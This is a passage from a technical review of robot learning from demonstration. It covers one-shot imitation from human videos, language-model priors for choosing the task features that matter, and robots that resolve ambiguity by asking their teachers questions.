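| Use of the video | Section chosen by progress | 45% |
| Use of the video | Section chosen by progress, target follows the video (full system) | 62% |
| Predictions before acting | None | 34% |
| Predictions before acting | Place in the video | 43% |
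| Predictions before acting | Place in the video, with future views predicted alongside the actions | 55% |
| Predictions before acting | Place in the video, then future views, then actions (full system) | 62% |

Given the whole video at once, HOST did about as well as the earlier methods. Choosing the section of the video by progress instead of clock time added 16 points, and making the training target follow the video added another 17. So a large part of the difficulty was knowing which moment of the video applied. Predicting future views also helped, especially when the actions depended on those views.

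Chen and colleagues also tested the robot in conditions that differed from the video. Success fell by one point under different lighting and colours, four with unfamiliar objects, and six in a different scene. It fell by nine when someone moved an object while the robot was working, which means the robot usually recovered its place in the video after an interruption.

These losses are small compared with those of the policies that followed a camera viewpoint or a towel instead of their instruction, and suggest that HOST doesn't depend much on the background or the exact look of the objects. But ignoring the change was correct in each of these tests, so a robot that always ignored colour would pass them all and still fail when a teacher wanted only the green cups.

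HOST can also store and reuse videos. When someone requests a task, it compares the instruction and current scene with those of each stored video, and asks for a new video if none is similar enough. The researchers warn that this may stop working as the collection grows, because two tasks can have almost the same instruction and scene. This would happen if teachers wanted the same dishes put away in different ways.

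### Inferring actions from pictures

HOST handles the difference between human and robot bodies by predicting images. *See Once, Then Act* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ViVLA, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. ViVLA instead looks for a vocabulary of movements that people and robots share.

ViVLA's vocabulary consists of latent actions, codes that summarise how one frame turns into a later one. An encoder takes both frames and selects a code from a small set. A decoder then has to reconstruct the second frame from only the first frame and the code. If the hand moved left between the frames, the code has to convey this, without anyone labelling the movement.

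A code learned this way may mean one thing for a human hand and another for a gripper. To prevent this, the researchers take a code from one recording, such as a hand moving left, and apply it to a frame from another, such as a robot at rest. The decoder generates the resulting picture, and the encoder must recover the original code from it. Another network penalises unrealistic pictures, partly to stop the decoder from hiding the code in them as a pattern.

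A vision-language model then learns to identify the latent actions in the video and to predict the robot's own next actions. The researchers hide random parts of the video during training so that the model has to use the rest. They also have it output a whole sequence of actions at once. If it output them one at a time, it could learn to predict each action from the true previous one and make little use of the video, much like the policies that copied the expert's last action.

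ViVLA trained on 892,911 samples. About a tenth came from 7,421 human videos in which software replaced the person with a rendered robot performing the same movement. Most of the others were pairs of existing recordings with very similar written instructions. Details the instructions leave out, such as which side of the mug to grasp, can differ freely within a pair, so ViVLA will tend to learn that they are incidental.

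On five new tasks with a real robot, including beating a drum and pouring from a bowl, ViVLA succeeded in 74% of trials when given one human video. A policy given only instructions succeeded in 10%. In simulation, ViVLA succeeded almost as often with videos of a different robot arm (63%) as with videos of its own (65%). The simulation compared only robot arms, so it is weaker evidence about how well ViVLA handles videos of human hands.

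### Which part of the video to use, and when

A different group also got a weak result from using a human video, as HOST did with the whole video. *One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that simply adding a human video to the input of π0.5 made it worse at new tasks. Its average over 26 simulated tasks fell from 10.5% to 6.9%.

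Their system, CapPro, raised this average to 29.5%. It takes eight frames from the video, marks each with its position in time, and compares them with the robot's current view to extract what matters at that point. In training, it also has to describe the current phase in words. Placing a fan, for example, has the phases "Approach and grasp the fan", "Move and rotate the fan" and "Place the fan". The descriptions are unnecessary after training.

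When the researchers replaced the phase descriptions with one description of the whole task, success on the 13 training tasks rose from 68.9% to 76.5%, but success on new tasks fell to 12.7%. A likely explanation is that a single description rewards the network for recognising a familiar task, after which it can use a movement it already knows, and this does not help with an unfamiliar task. Phases such as approaching and grasping recur in many tasks, so learning to recognise them in a video is also useful for new ones. Judging such systems on their training tasks can therefore be misleading, because the version that was worse at using a new video scored higher on those tasks.

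CapPro raised success rates least on close variants of its training tasks, from 34.5% to 44.8%. The rate rose from 2.5% to 29.0% on tasks with different objects or ways of handling them, and from 4.0% to 20.7% on tasks that combined several manipulations. On a real robot, CapPro folded trousers in seven of ten trials and sorted workpieces in two of ten, while the same policy without a video failed every trial of both tasks. Folding trousers was not an entirely new kind of task, since CapPro's training had included folding a short-sleeved garment.

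Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, let the robot choose what to watch. The method, also from October 2026, needs no extra training. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, plans the task and calls on other programs to see and move, including a vision-language-action model for grasping. It can look up a demonstration at four levels of detail:

1. Sixteen still images that span the whole task.
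2. A written list of phases, divided at each grasp and release.
3. An index of important moments, such as the first grasp or the closing of a door.
4. Short clips of any phase or moment, from either camera.

The model reads the first three levels before it plans. It opens a clip only when it needs one, typically just before a contact or after something has gone wrong. In one episode, the gripper closed on the top of a coffee pot and failed to hold it. The model opened the clip of the demonstrator's grasp, saw that the demonstrator had held the pot by its handle, and tried again there. It used its own cameras to find the handle because the pot was in a different place in the video.

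The table shows success on long simulated tasks. In one test the instruction differed from the demonstrated task, and in the other the objects had swapped places.

| Demonstration available | Changed instruction | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| None, only written notes from earlier attempts | 85% | 72% |
| Still images | 86% | 74% |
| Whole video | 84% | 66% |
| All four levels, with clips on request | 90% | 84% |

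Each figure for a video condition comes from 50 episodes, so differences of a few points mean little. The 18-point gap between the whole video and clips on request in the second test is harder to attribute to chance. As with HOST and CapPro, the robot benefited from seeing the relevant part of the video when it needed it, and the complete video was no better than no video.

Bao and colleagues did not face the embodiment gap, because their demonstrations came from people steering the same simulated robot, with camera views like those the model used during the test. They also settled much of the interpretation in advance. Their list of phases included the conditions for success, and they instructed the model in the prompt to take positions from its own cameras rather than from the demonstration. When the instruction changed, they specified in the prompt which parts of the demonstration no longer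 applied. The experiment is therefore good evidence about when to consult a video, but weak evidence that a model can tell for itself which details of the video matter.

### Misunderstanding the task or failing to carry it out

A robot that drops a cup may have understood perfectly well where the cup should go. Another may place a cup neatly on the wrong saucer. A success rate counts both as failures. It is the product of two quantities:

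P(success) = P(right interpretation) × P(success | right interpretation)

HOST's 62% could mean that it always understood the video and executed the task 62% of the time, or that it misunderstood 38% of the videos and never fumbled. It could also mean about 79% for each. (The formula leaves out lucky successes after a misunderstanding, which are possible when the scene offers little else to do.)

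Chen and colleagues tested ViVLA with one source of information removed at a time, which gives a partial answer. They ran ten trials of each of five tasks, two from its training and three new. They had randomly left out the video during training, so the model had already been trained on inputs without it.

| Information given | Trained tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Video and instruction | 95% | 70% |
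| Video only | 95% | 63% |
| Instruction only | 90% | 13% |

The robot hardly needed the video on the trained tasks, so its success there doesn't show whether it can read one. On the new tasks, most of the improvement came from the video, and also stating the task in words added only two successes in 30 trials. If ViVLA had often misread the videos, the words would probably have helped more, although the low score in the last row suggests that it also had trouble using the words. The researchers report that imprecise grasping and placing caused most of its failures on new tasks.

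The best fine-tuned policy in the HOST experiments didn't have to work out the task from a video, but it still failed 44% of the time after 50 robot demonstrations of a single task. It had little left to interpret, so most of those failures were probably failures of execution. Many of HOST's own failures may have had the same cause, since it used the same robot on the same tasks. Bao and colleagues found something similar. Their model opened an average of 21.2 clips in failed episodes, compared with 4.3 in successful ones, and kept returning to the same kind of grasp or fixture without the robot getting any better at it.

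HOST's predicted images could separate the two kinds of failure more directly. If the images show the cup on the correct saucer and the robot then drops it, the execution failed. If they show the wrong saucer, the robot inferred the wrong task from the video before it moved. Chen and colleagues show examples of accurate predictions but do not classify the failed trials this way.

Success rates can also make a robot's understanding look better than it is. If a robot sees someone put a red cup on a saucer and is then given only one cup and one saucer, it will succeed whether it has learned "red cup", "any cup" or "whatever is there". To tell which it has learned, evaluators would have to put a blue cup and a red bowl in the test scene and record which one the robot reached for, even if it failed to pick it up. None of the four systems from 2025 and 2026 faced this kind of test after a human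 video. Their results show that a robot can use a single video to perform a task it could not otherwise do, but not how it would choose between two tasks that fit the video equally well.

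## The view that language and general knowledge should say what matters

A few words can resolve an ambiguity in a video. If a person puts a red cup on a saucer and says "the cups go on the saucers", the robot has a reason to treat the colour as incidental. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes demonstrations and language as complementary, with demonstrations showing how to act and language specifying what is important. The features that matter are often categories such as "electronics" or "fragile things", whose members share no shape or colour. A teacher would need many demonstrations to convey such a category, but can simply name it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore proposes using language to specify the features and demonstrations to show how to weigh them.

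Supporters of this view also want robots to use general knowledge. A teacher may never mention that coffee ruins a laptop but not a wooden bowl. A large language model can supply such facts because they appear many times in its training text.

In the green ball example, the teacher's words can also serve as evidence. Suppose the teacher grips the ball and says "collect the balls". These words rule out "any green object" and "any object". They also count against "green ball", because someone who wanted only green balls would usually mention the colour. Say that such a teacher would leave out the colour one time in five, and that a teacher who wanted every ball would use these words nine times in ten. With equal starting probabilities and the size principle, the words raise the probability of "any ball" from 0.17 to 0.60. This result depends on the one-in-five figure, which is a guess about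 how people talk. The figure would be too low for a teacher who doesn't mention green because they think it obvious that only green balls belong in the box.

### Language models as a task prior

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used a language model to decide what a policy should see. Their method works as follows:

1. A vision program lists the objects in the camera image with their colours and textures.
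2. The language model GPT-4 receives the teacher's instruction and answers, for each type of object and each colour, whether it matters.
3. The system sets the pixels of relevant objects to one and all other pixels to zero.
4. The policy learns from the demonstrations by behaviour cloning, but sees only these masks.

The policies that based their actions on a towel or a camera viewpoint had received an instruction and ignored it. Here the instruction determines what the policy sees, so the policy can't ignore it. It also can't base its actions on the towel unless GPT-4 marks towels as relevant.

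In simulation, policies trained with the masks needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary behaviour cloning. Some tasks required general knowledge, such as picking up "something to drink water out of" from 29 kinds of object. Policies did about as well when GPT-4 chose the relevant features as when 18 people chose them by hand, and using GPT-4 took people much less time. But three of the researchers had decided which features were correct for each test, so the experiment measured agreement with ordinary expectations, which a particular user may not share.

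In Bayesian terms, such a mask gives zero probability to every task that depends on a hidden feature. As with the gaps in a learned prior, no number of demonstrations can raise that probability. Peng and colleagues also tried a more cautious version in which the policy receives the original image as well as the mask. It still outperformed behaviour cloning when they changed colours or added distracting objects.

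### Penalising the reward for using the wrong details

Masked IRL applies the idea to inverse reinforcement learning and makes the mask easier to override. In its test task, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each moment: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A neural network takes this state s and an instruction ℓ and outputs a reward r(s | ℓ). The same network serves users with different preferences, and the instruction specifies which preference applies.

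The language model GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and marks each of the 19 components as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). For "Stay away from the laptop", it should mark the positions of the hand and the laptop. Training then adds a penalty:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j. The factor (1 − mⱼ) is zero for relevant components, so the network pays only when its reward changes because an irrelevant component has changed. The full objective is

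minimise L_IRL + λ L_mask

where L_IRL is low when the noisily rational model makes the demonstrations probable, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The mask doesn't specify whether the robot should approach the laptop or avoid it, or how strongly. The network still has to learn that from the demonstrations and their instructions.

A hard mask would set the components marked irrelevant to zero before they reached the network. The penalty acts as a soft mask, which the demonstrations can outweigh. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, but using it would reduce L_IRL by 0.5 and add 0.2 to the penalty term. The total would fall by 0.3, so training would still make the reward depend on the laptop's position. With a hard mask, the robot could not learn to use that position, just as the robot with no feature for the distance to its teacher's body could not learn to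 use that distance.

Hwang and colleagues compared the two in simulation. They built users' preferences from five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the tilt of the mug. A user could want more of a feature, want less of it, or not care. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the user who cares about none of the features. The researchers trained on 40 of these, then fine-tuned and tested on 30 others, with objects in unfamiliar positions. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories.

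Masked IRL outperformed earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15%. It generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference, while a network that received the instruction only as an input needed on average 4.7 times as many to do equally well. Hard masks worked well when the researchers supplied perfect ones, but poorly when GPT-4o generated them, especially with more demonstrations. This would be expected if the demonstrations contained evidence that a mask was wrong but the network could not use that evidence.

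For the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers used each network, without further training, to choose the best of the recorded movements, and calculated how much worse its choice was than the truly best one. With GPT-4o's masks, this loss was 44.8% smaller than for the network that received the instruction only as an input, and with perfect masks it was 59.4% smaller. The test only involved choosing among movements that people had guided, so it doesn't measure how well the robot would plan and carry out its own.

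### When the instruction is vague too

People often say "stay away" without saying from what. Hwang and colleagues use the demonstration to infer the missing object. They give another language model, GPT-5, the vague instruction, the demonstrated trajectory, and the shortest path between the same two points. The model then looks for a clearer instruction that explains why the two paths differ. If the teacher's path curves around the table, "stay away" becomes "stay away from the table". If several explanations fit, the system keeps them all and trains on each.

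The researchers tested instructions that left out the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). Each preference concerned either the table, the laptop or the person, and the clarified instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. The results table shows how clarification affected the masks.

| Instruction given to GPT-4o | Marked components that were relevant | Relevant components that it marked |
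|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

The two columns correspond to the two ways of misreading a demonstration. Marking too many components as relevant lets the robot copy incidental details, and marking too few makes it likely to disregard something the teacher cares about. Clarification greatly reduced the first error and slightly increased the second, leaving about one relevant component in eight unmarked. A soft mask suits this pattern because the demonstrations can restore a component that the mask wrongly discourages. With clarified instructions, Masked IRL generalised better to new preferences than any of the alternatives. But the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so a typical round would probably have helped less.

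The comparison with the shortest path works only if whatever the teacher cares about causes a detour. If the laptop is nowhere near the direct route, a teacher who wants to protect it will take that route, and there will be no detour to explain. If the teacher makes a wide curve out of habit, GPT-5 will still look for an object that explains it. The engineers have also limited the possible answers, because the prompt tells GPT-5 to consider only the table, the laptop and the person.

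### Teachers who point out what matters

CIVIL, the system that Dai and colleagues built, relies on the teacher to identify what is relevant. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, such as a cup and a coffee machine, and talks while demonstrating: "pick up the cup", "look at the light on the machine". A vision program finds the marked and mentioned objects in the recording. The system then learns in two phases:

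1. It blacks out everything else in the images and trains a policy on what is left. Part of the network also has to predict the positions of the markers.
2. It trains a second image network to extract the same features from the full images. From then on the robot needs no markers, instructions or masks.

Software removes the markers from the recorded images so that the policy does not depend on them. The teacher can also record extra scenes with only markers and words, to help the second network recognise the relevant objects in new places without another demonstration.

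Dai and colleagues included misleading cues in their real-robot tasks. A tomato can always stood nearby when the teacher stirred vegetables, and a sauce bottle when the teacher scooped meat. A yellow cup always stood behind the button that the robot had to press. In the tests, the researchers changed these pairings and moved some of the relevant objects to new places. After 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than a method that took the instruction as an input and one that used masks to isolate the relevant objects in the image while the robot was working. The masking method succeeded less than 15% of the time, partly because it often lost track of an object once the gripper touched it. CIVIL avoids this problem because it needs masks only during training.

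In a simulated task, the robot had to open a drawer if a lamp was on and move a sliding door if it was off. A marker can't show whether a lamp is on, but mentioning the lamp kept it visible in the masked images. CIVIL learned the rule from 40 demonstrations.

Pointing things out takes time that the teacher could spend on more demonstrations. To account for this, Dai and colleagues gave ten people five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. The participants managed about nine demonstrations with markers and speech and eleven without. Using equal amounts of teaching time from the pooled data, policies trained with the markers and speech succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for those trained without them.

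Some of the difference came from precision. The cup always started in the same place, yet the robot failed to pick it up in 48% of tests without the extra information and 15% with it. Learning to predict the markers' positions probably taught it to locate the cup more precisely. Eight of the ten participants had used robots before, and people with less experience may be worse at judging what information a robot needs. Dai and colleagues also warn that any teacher may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one.

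### Making the intent explicit before acting

Other systems turn a demonstration into a more explicit description that guides the robot's actions. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, extended ICRT, the policy that takes demonstrations as prompts. They add to each moment of a recording a line of five points, which mark where the gripper will be in the camera image at equal intervals from then until the end of the task. A vision-language model finds the gripper in each frame, so nobody has to draw the lines.

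At each step in a new scene, the policy first predicts such a line and then its next actions. The training error is the error in the actions plus 0.3 times the error in the line. The researchers also hide a random share of the lines in the part the policy has to predict, so that the policy doesn't depend on them too heavily.

Tests on a real robot used 12 new tasks, such as poking a toy lion or putting a dumpling in a red box. Every scene allowed several tasks, so the robot needed the demonstration to identify the intended one.

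| Use of the lines | Poking | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| None (ICRT) | 48.3% | 22.5% |
| Predicted by the policy, but absent from the demonstration | 51.7% | 40.8% |
| Present in the demonstration, but not predicted while acting | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| Both | 71.7% | 60.0% |

Adding the lines to the demonstration as well as having the policy predict them raised success by about 20 points on both kinds of task. In simulation, though, the version that skipped predicting lines while acting succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 33% for the full system. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that errors in the predicted lines spread to the actions.

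The lines also help to separate failures to infer the task from failures to carry it out. The researchers examined 20 failed attempts to put a tomato in a grey bowl and 20 to poke a toy hippo. The line led to the wrong object or bowl in 40% of the tomato failures and to the wrong object in 45% of the hippo failures. The robot poked the hippo successfully in 60% of its main trials, so roughly 18% of attempts failed because it inferred the wrong task and 22% because it carried out the right one badly. But a line that ends at the tomato doesn't show whether the robot has learned to target the tomato or whichever object is red.

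*StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns demonstrations into words. A vision-language model divides each recording into steps and describes the goal of each, such as reaching for the handle of a blue mug. A simple program adds the movement in text, as distances in the room and as a path across the image. When the robot receives an instruction, the system retrieves the recording with the most similar instruction and gives its description to the policy, along with a few images. During training, the policy also describes its current step and next movement in words. It skips this when controlling the robot, because generating the words would make each action about 36 times slower.

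The researchers tested which part of the demonstration the policy needed. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 98.8% of trials with either text and images or text alone, and in 92.9% with images alone. On a version with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and wording, the figures were 85.1% with both, 84.4% with text alone and 75.7% with images alone. So the text provided nearly all the information the policy used. But this text contains measured distances and image coordinates, which no teacher would say aloud, so the result supports describing demonstrations in text more than replacing them with ordinary speech.

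Xu and colleagues also gave the same trained policy no demonstration or one of a different task, while leaving the instruction correct.

| Group of LIBERO tasks | Correct demonstration | None | Wrong demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.6% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Object | 99.0% | 94.4% | 52.0% |
| Goal | 99.6% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Long | 96.8% | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| Average | 98.8% | 62.4% | 44.9% |

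The Goal tasks have similar scenes but require different outcomes, so the scene provides little information about which task is intended. Given the wrong demonstration, the policy failed every one of them, even though it also had the right instruction. The researchers infer that it uses the demonstration to decide what the task is. The danger is that a misleading description can override what the user asked for. Since StellaVLA retrieves demonstrations by comparing instructions, this could happen whenever two users word different tasks the same way.

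The evidence from the real robot is weaker. StellaVLA succeeded in 85% of trials on familiar tasks and 75% when colours or objects changed, but like the other policies, it never completed the one new task. Removing the demonstration changed its next action by less than 0.5% of the normal variation in actions. Xu and colleagues note that such small changes can add up over a whole task, but the robot may have made little use of the demonstration.

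### When the model's idea of what matters is wrong

The main objection to relying on general knowledge is that it describes people in general, but the robot works for one person. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* against the masks that some of them had helped to develop. A person asks a robot to throw away a can and wants it to keep clear of electronics on the way. The instruction mentions only the can, so the language model leaves a drill on the floor out of the mask. The policy then gets no information about the drill, so demonstrations of walking around it can't teach the robot to avoid it.

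They respond by having the system look for behaviour that the mask can't explain, which means finding two demonstrations that look the same after masking but contain clearly different movements. For example, the person steers the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The system describes both scenes to GPT-4, tells it that the behaviour differed, and asks what hidden preference could explain the difference. If the answer is "avoid electronics", the system makes a new mask that includes drills and laptops.

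In nine simulated scenarios, policies trained this way tended to do better than those that used the instruction alone, although the improvement was statistically significant in only four. A real four-legged robot learned to walk around a laptop after demonstrations that involved only a drill, and it still walked across a pair of trousers. This is impressive generalisation from a single object, but the test didn't establish that the robot had learned the right category, because a robot that avoided all hard objects would have done the same. The researchers could have tested for this by putting a brick on the floor.

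Another reply is that the user can correct a wrong mask in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a system that lets a user watch the robot's planned movement and object to it. A language model can then edit the list of features in the reward by adding a missing feature, widening one that is too specific, and removing irrelevant ones. If the user says "Don't burn yourself on the stove", for example, the model might add the distance to the stove, widen this to all sources of heat, and remove the distance to the fridge. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

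In seven simulated scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. A method that starts from a long list of features and can only remove them scored between 0.43 and 1.00. In separate tests of each operation, the language model made the wrong change in 8.6% of cases when adding, 5.7% when widening and 3.8% when removing. Users can correct a mistake in the next round if they notice its effect, but they may not notice that the robot has stopped considering something until the scene changes and it begins to matter.

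Widening a feature relies on the same general knowledge that caused the original problem. If someone wants the robot to avoid the stove because its paint is wet, extending this to kettles would be a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. Their user study didn't test these, because they assigned the 12 participants preferences like keeping coffee away from electronics. Participants rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than the removal-only method or one that could only add features.

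In Peng and colleagues' user study, 12 people chose their own preferences, such as a favourite food for the robot to pick up. GPT-4 spread its probability over more possible answers for these personal preferences than for common ones such as avoiding hot objects. The system asks the user only when this spread is large. Policies trained on the users' answers did better than those trained on GPT-4's best guess.

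## The view that the robot should ask

Supporters of asking think the teacher knows the fact that would resolve many ambiguities. For example, a language model cannot know a particular person's favourite food, so the system that Peng and colleagues built asks the user when GPT-4 is unsure. Shah and colleagues' learner could still infer the rule about the fork and the spoon after 71 demonstrations, and one answer from a teacher would have removed it.

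Answers can also narrow the possibilities quickly. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify which of 20 features matter, out of about a million possible combinations. But the teacher has to understand each question, and the robot has to notice that it needs to ask.

### What a robot can ask

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three types of query. In a label query, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation, such as an unusual starting position for its arm, and asks the teacher to show the task from there. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the height matters.

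A "yes" to a label query gives the robot another example, possibly one that no teacher would have shown. In one experiment, the robot proposed pouring cereal from a direction that none of the participants had used, probably because the arm was hard to guide there. A robot that relied only on the demonstrations could have taken the usual direction as part of the task. A "no" is less useful because it doesn't show which part of the movement was wrong.

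Feature queries can make the other types of query more productive. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) gives the example of pouring water into a cup. If the teacher says that height doesn't matter at the start, the robot can propose starting from a very different height and expect approval. If height matters at the end, the robot should propose heights close to the demonstrated ones to find the limits of the acceptable range.

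The 2012 study first examined what people ask. For each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles like a sandwich, 12 participants watched two videos, questioned the experimenter and then did the task themselves. They asked about 41 questions each, and 81% were yes-or-no questions. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two prepared questions.

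| Type of query | Example from Simon | Share of people's own questions | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14% | 14 s | 3 s |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 4% | 7 s | 24 s |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 82% | 10 s | 7 s |

Thirteen of the 18 teachers thought the feature queries were the smartest, and 11 thought the demonstration queries were the least smart. Ten found label queries the easiest to answer, though the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Simon always used the same type of query for the same skill, so the skill may have influenced these opinions. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants not to ask what the tasks were for. This probably raised the share of feature queries, since knowing the purpose of a task can settle several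 features at once.

Some teachers had trouble with the feature queries. The experimenter had to repeat the question for several of them, none of whom were native English speakers. Excluding these cases, teachers took about 4 seconds on average to answer. One teacher couldn't answer yes or no to a question about pouring from different heights because "it depended". Another said yes to a way of pouring cereal but wrote afterwards that it would work only with a full box. A robot that accepts only "yes" and "no" would miss these conditions, so Cakmak and Thomaz recommend building robots that can also interpret answers like "sometimes".

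### Choosing a question by expected information

A robot that can ask only a few questions should choose those that are likely to reduce its uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the readings of a demonstration have probabilities p, their entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

It is zero when one reading is certain. The expected information from a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

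I(q) = H − Σₐ P(a) Hₐ

where P(a) is the probability of answer a, and Hₐ is the entropy that would remain after it.

After one green ball, the earlier calculation with the size principle gave "green ball" a probability of 1/2, "any green object" 1/4, "any ball" 1/6 and "any object" 1/12. The entropy is 1.73 bits. If the robot asks whether the type of object matters, a "yes" leaves "green ball" at 3/4 and "any ball" at 1/4, and a "no" leaves "any green object" at 3/4 and "any object" at 1/4. The entropy is 0.81 bits after either answer, so the question reduces it by 1.73 − 0.81 = 0.92 bits. Asking whether colour matters would reduce it by 0.81 bits, so the robot should ask about type first.

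| What the robot could ask | Type of query | Probability of "yes" | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the type matter? | Feature | 0.67 | 0.92 bits |
| Does the colour matter? | Feature | 0.75 | 0.81 bits |
| Would a green cube do? | Label | 0.33 | 0.92 bits |
| Would a blue ball do? | Label | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| Would a blue cube do? | Label | 0.08 | 0.41 bits |
| Can you show me another one? | Demonstration | – | 0.74 bits |

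The best yes-or-no questions are the ones whose answers the robot can least predict. Asking about a blue cube is a poor choice because the robot already expects a "no". The last row is calculated on the assumption that the teacher picks at random among the acceptable objects. The robot then gives a 69% probability to seeing another green ball, so a further demonstration provides less information than a question about either type or colour, even though it takes the teacher longer. Together, those two questions provide all 1.73 bits and identify the task.

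These figures also assume that teachers never answer wrongly. If 2% of answers to the type question were wrong, it would provide 0.78 bits, and a question about colour that teachers always answered correctly would be the better choice. At 10%, the type question would provide only 0.48 bits. How easily people can answer a question should therefore count for more than small differences in expected information.

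*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a robot that asks a question when a request is ambiguous, such as "bring me a drink" when several drinks are in view. The robot calculates how much information it can expect to gain by asking about colour, size, shape, text, material or illustration, and asks about the one with the highest expected gain. If two are tied, it picks the one that people find easier to remember, according to a survey of 1,200 people. The system identified the intended object in 88.5% of cases on a set of 120 scenes. But memorability only breaks exact ties, so the robot would still choose a confusing question if its expected gain were slightly higher.

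That system deals with ambiguous instructions, as does *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), which uses dialogues with one to three rounds of questions to train a robot policy to work out what the user wants before it moves. The same formula applies to demonstrations, but the robot must also find words or gestures for what it is unsure about. A demonstration may leave it unsure about an angle or position that most people have no name for, whereas an instruction already names the kind of object.

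### The cup and the coaster

One way around this problem is to ask by moving. Franzese, Celemin and Kober (2020), in *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection*, start from a single demonstration in which a person guides a robot's gripper to a cup standing on a coaster. The next time, the cup and the coaster are in different places. The recorded goal fits the cup's frame of reference and the coaster's equally well, so the robot could go to either. Their method, LIRA, works as follows:

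1. It divides the demonstration into segments and records where each one ends relative to every object.
2. If there are several demonstrations, it keeps the frames in which those end points vary least.
3. It uses some built-in knowledge to favour certain frames. For example, if an object moves along with the closed gripper, the gripper was probably reaching for that object in the previous segment.
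4. In the new scene, it calculates where each remaining frame would send the gripper, and groups the frames that lead to the same place.
5. If there is more than one group, it moves towards the goal of the largest group and waits for the teacher's reaction. Approval eliminates every frame outside the group. An objection eliminates the group, and the robot tries another.

The third step settles the cup-and-coaster case without the robot having to ask. After the grasp, the cup moves with the gripper and the coaster stays behind, so LIRA gives priority to the cup. Placing an object is harder, because nothing that happens afterwards shows which object the teacher was aiming for. In one test, a person taught the robot to sort apples and cucumbers into two crates, and then the researchers swapped the crates. The robot picked up the cucumber, moved towards the apple crate and stopped. A light push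 in the other direction corrected it.

LIRA doesn't ask about an ambiguity that makes no difference in the current scene. In another test, the robot learned to put a black box on top of a stack of two others. As long as those two stayed together, both frames gave the same goal. The robot didn't ask which one mattered until someone separated the two boxes. This avoids pointless questions, but the robot may need to ask after the teacher has left.

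Teachers can respond by marking the goal as right or wrong, by pushing the gripper in the right direction, or by moving it close to the correct goal. A push is more informative than marking the goal wrong, because it eliminates every goal in the other direction. When teachers respond by touch, LIRA treats no response as approval, so an inattentive teacher could confirm the wrong frame and permanently eliminate the right one.

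In the user study, twelve engineering students taught the robot to put box 1 on box 2, box 3 on box 4, and box 5 on box 6, in four arrangements. With the comparison system, the robot chose at random between frames that fitted equally well, and participants had to give a complete new demonstration after each failure. All participants succeeded after four demonstrations of about two minutes each. With LIRA, they gave one demonstration and then pushed the robot for about a second at a time. This cut learning time by at least half, and the robot never put a box in the wrong place. Participants also rated LIRA as less demanding on all six questions of a standard workload questionnaire.

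The comparison shows how much time a correction can save when a robot would otherwise guess, but the setting suited LIRA. The right frame was always among the candidates, and the teachers knew which box belonged where. When a goal depends on two objects, such as the middle of a box defined by its left and right edges, Franzese and colleagues add a candidate for every pair of frames. Ten frames add 45 candidates, and the robot may have to try several wrong places before it finds the right one.

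### Letting the teacher choose the features

A robot could also ask the teacher to select the features that matter from a list. In *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018) tested this with a robot that had to sort groceries into produce, snacks, tins and jars, and drinks. The robot could measure 84 features, including an object's size and colour, the angles of its own joints and the noise in the room.

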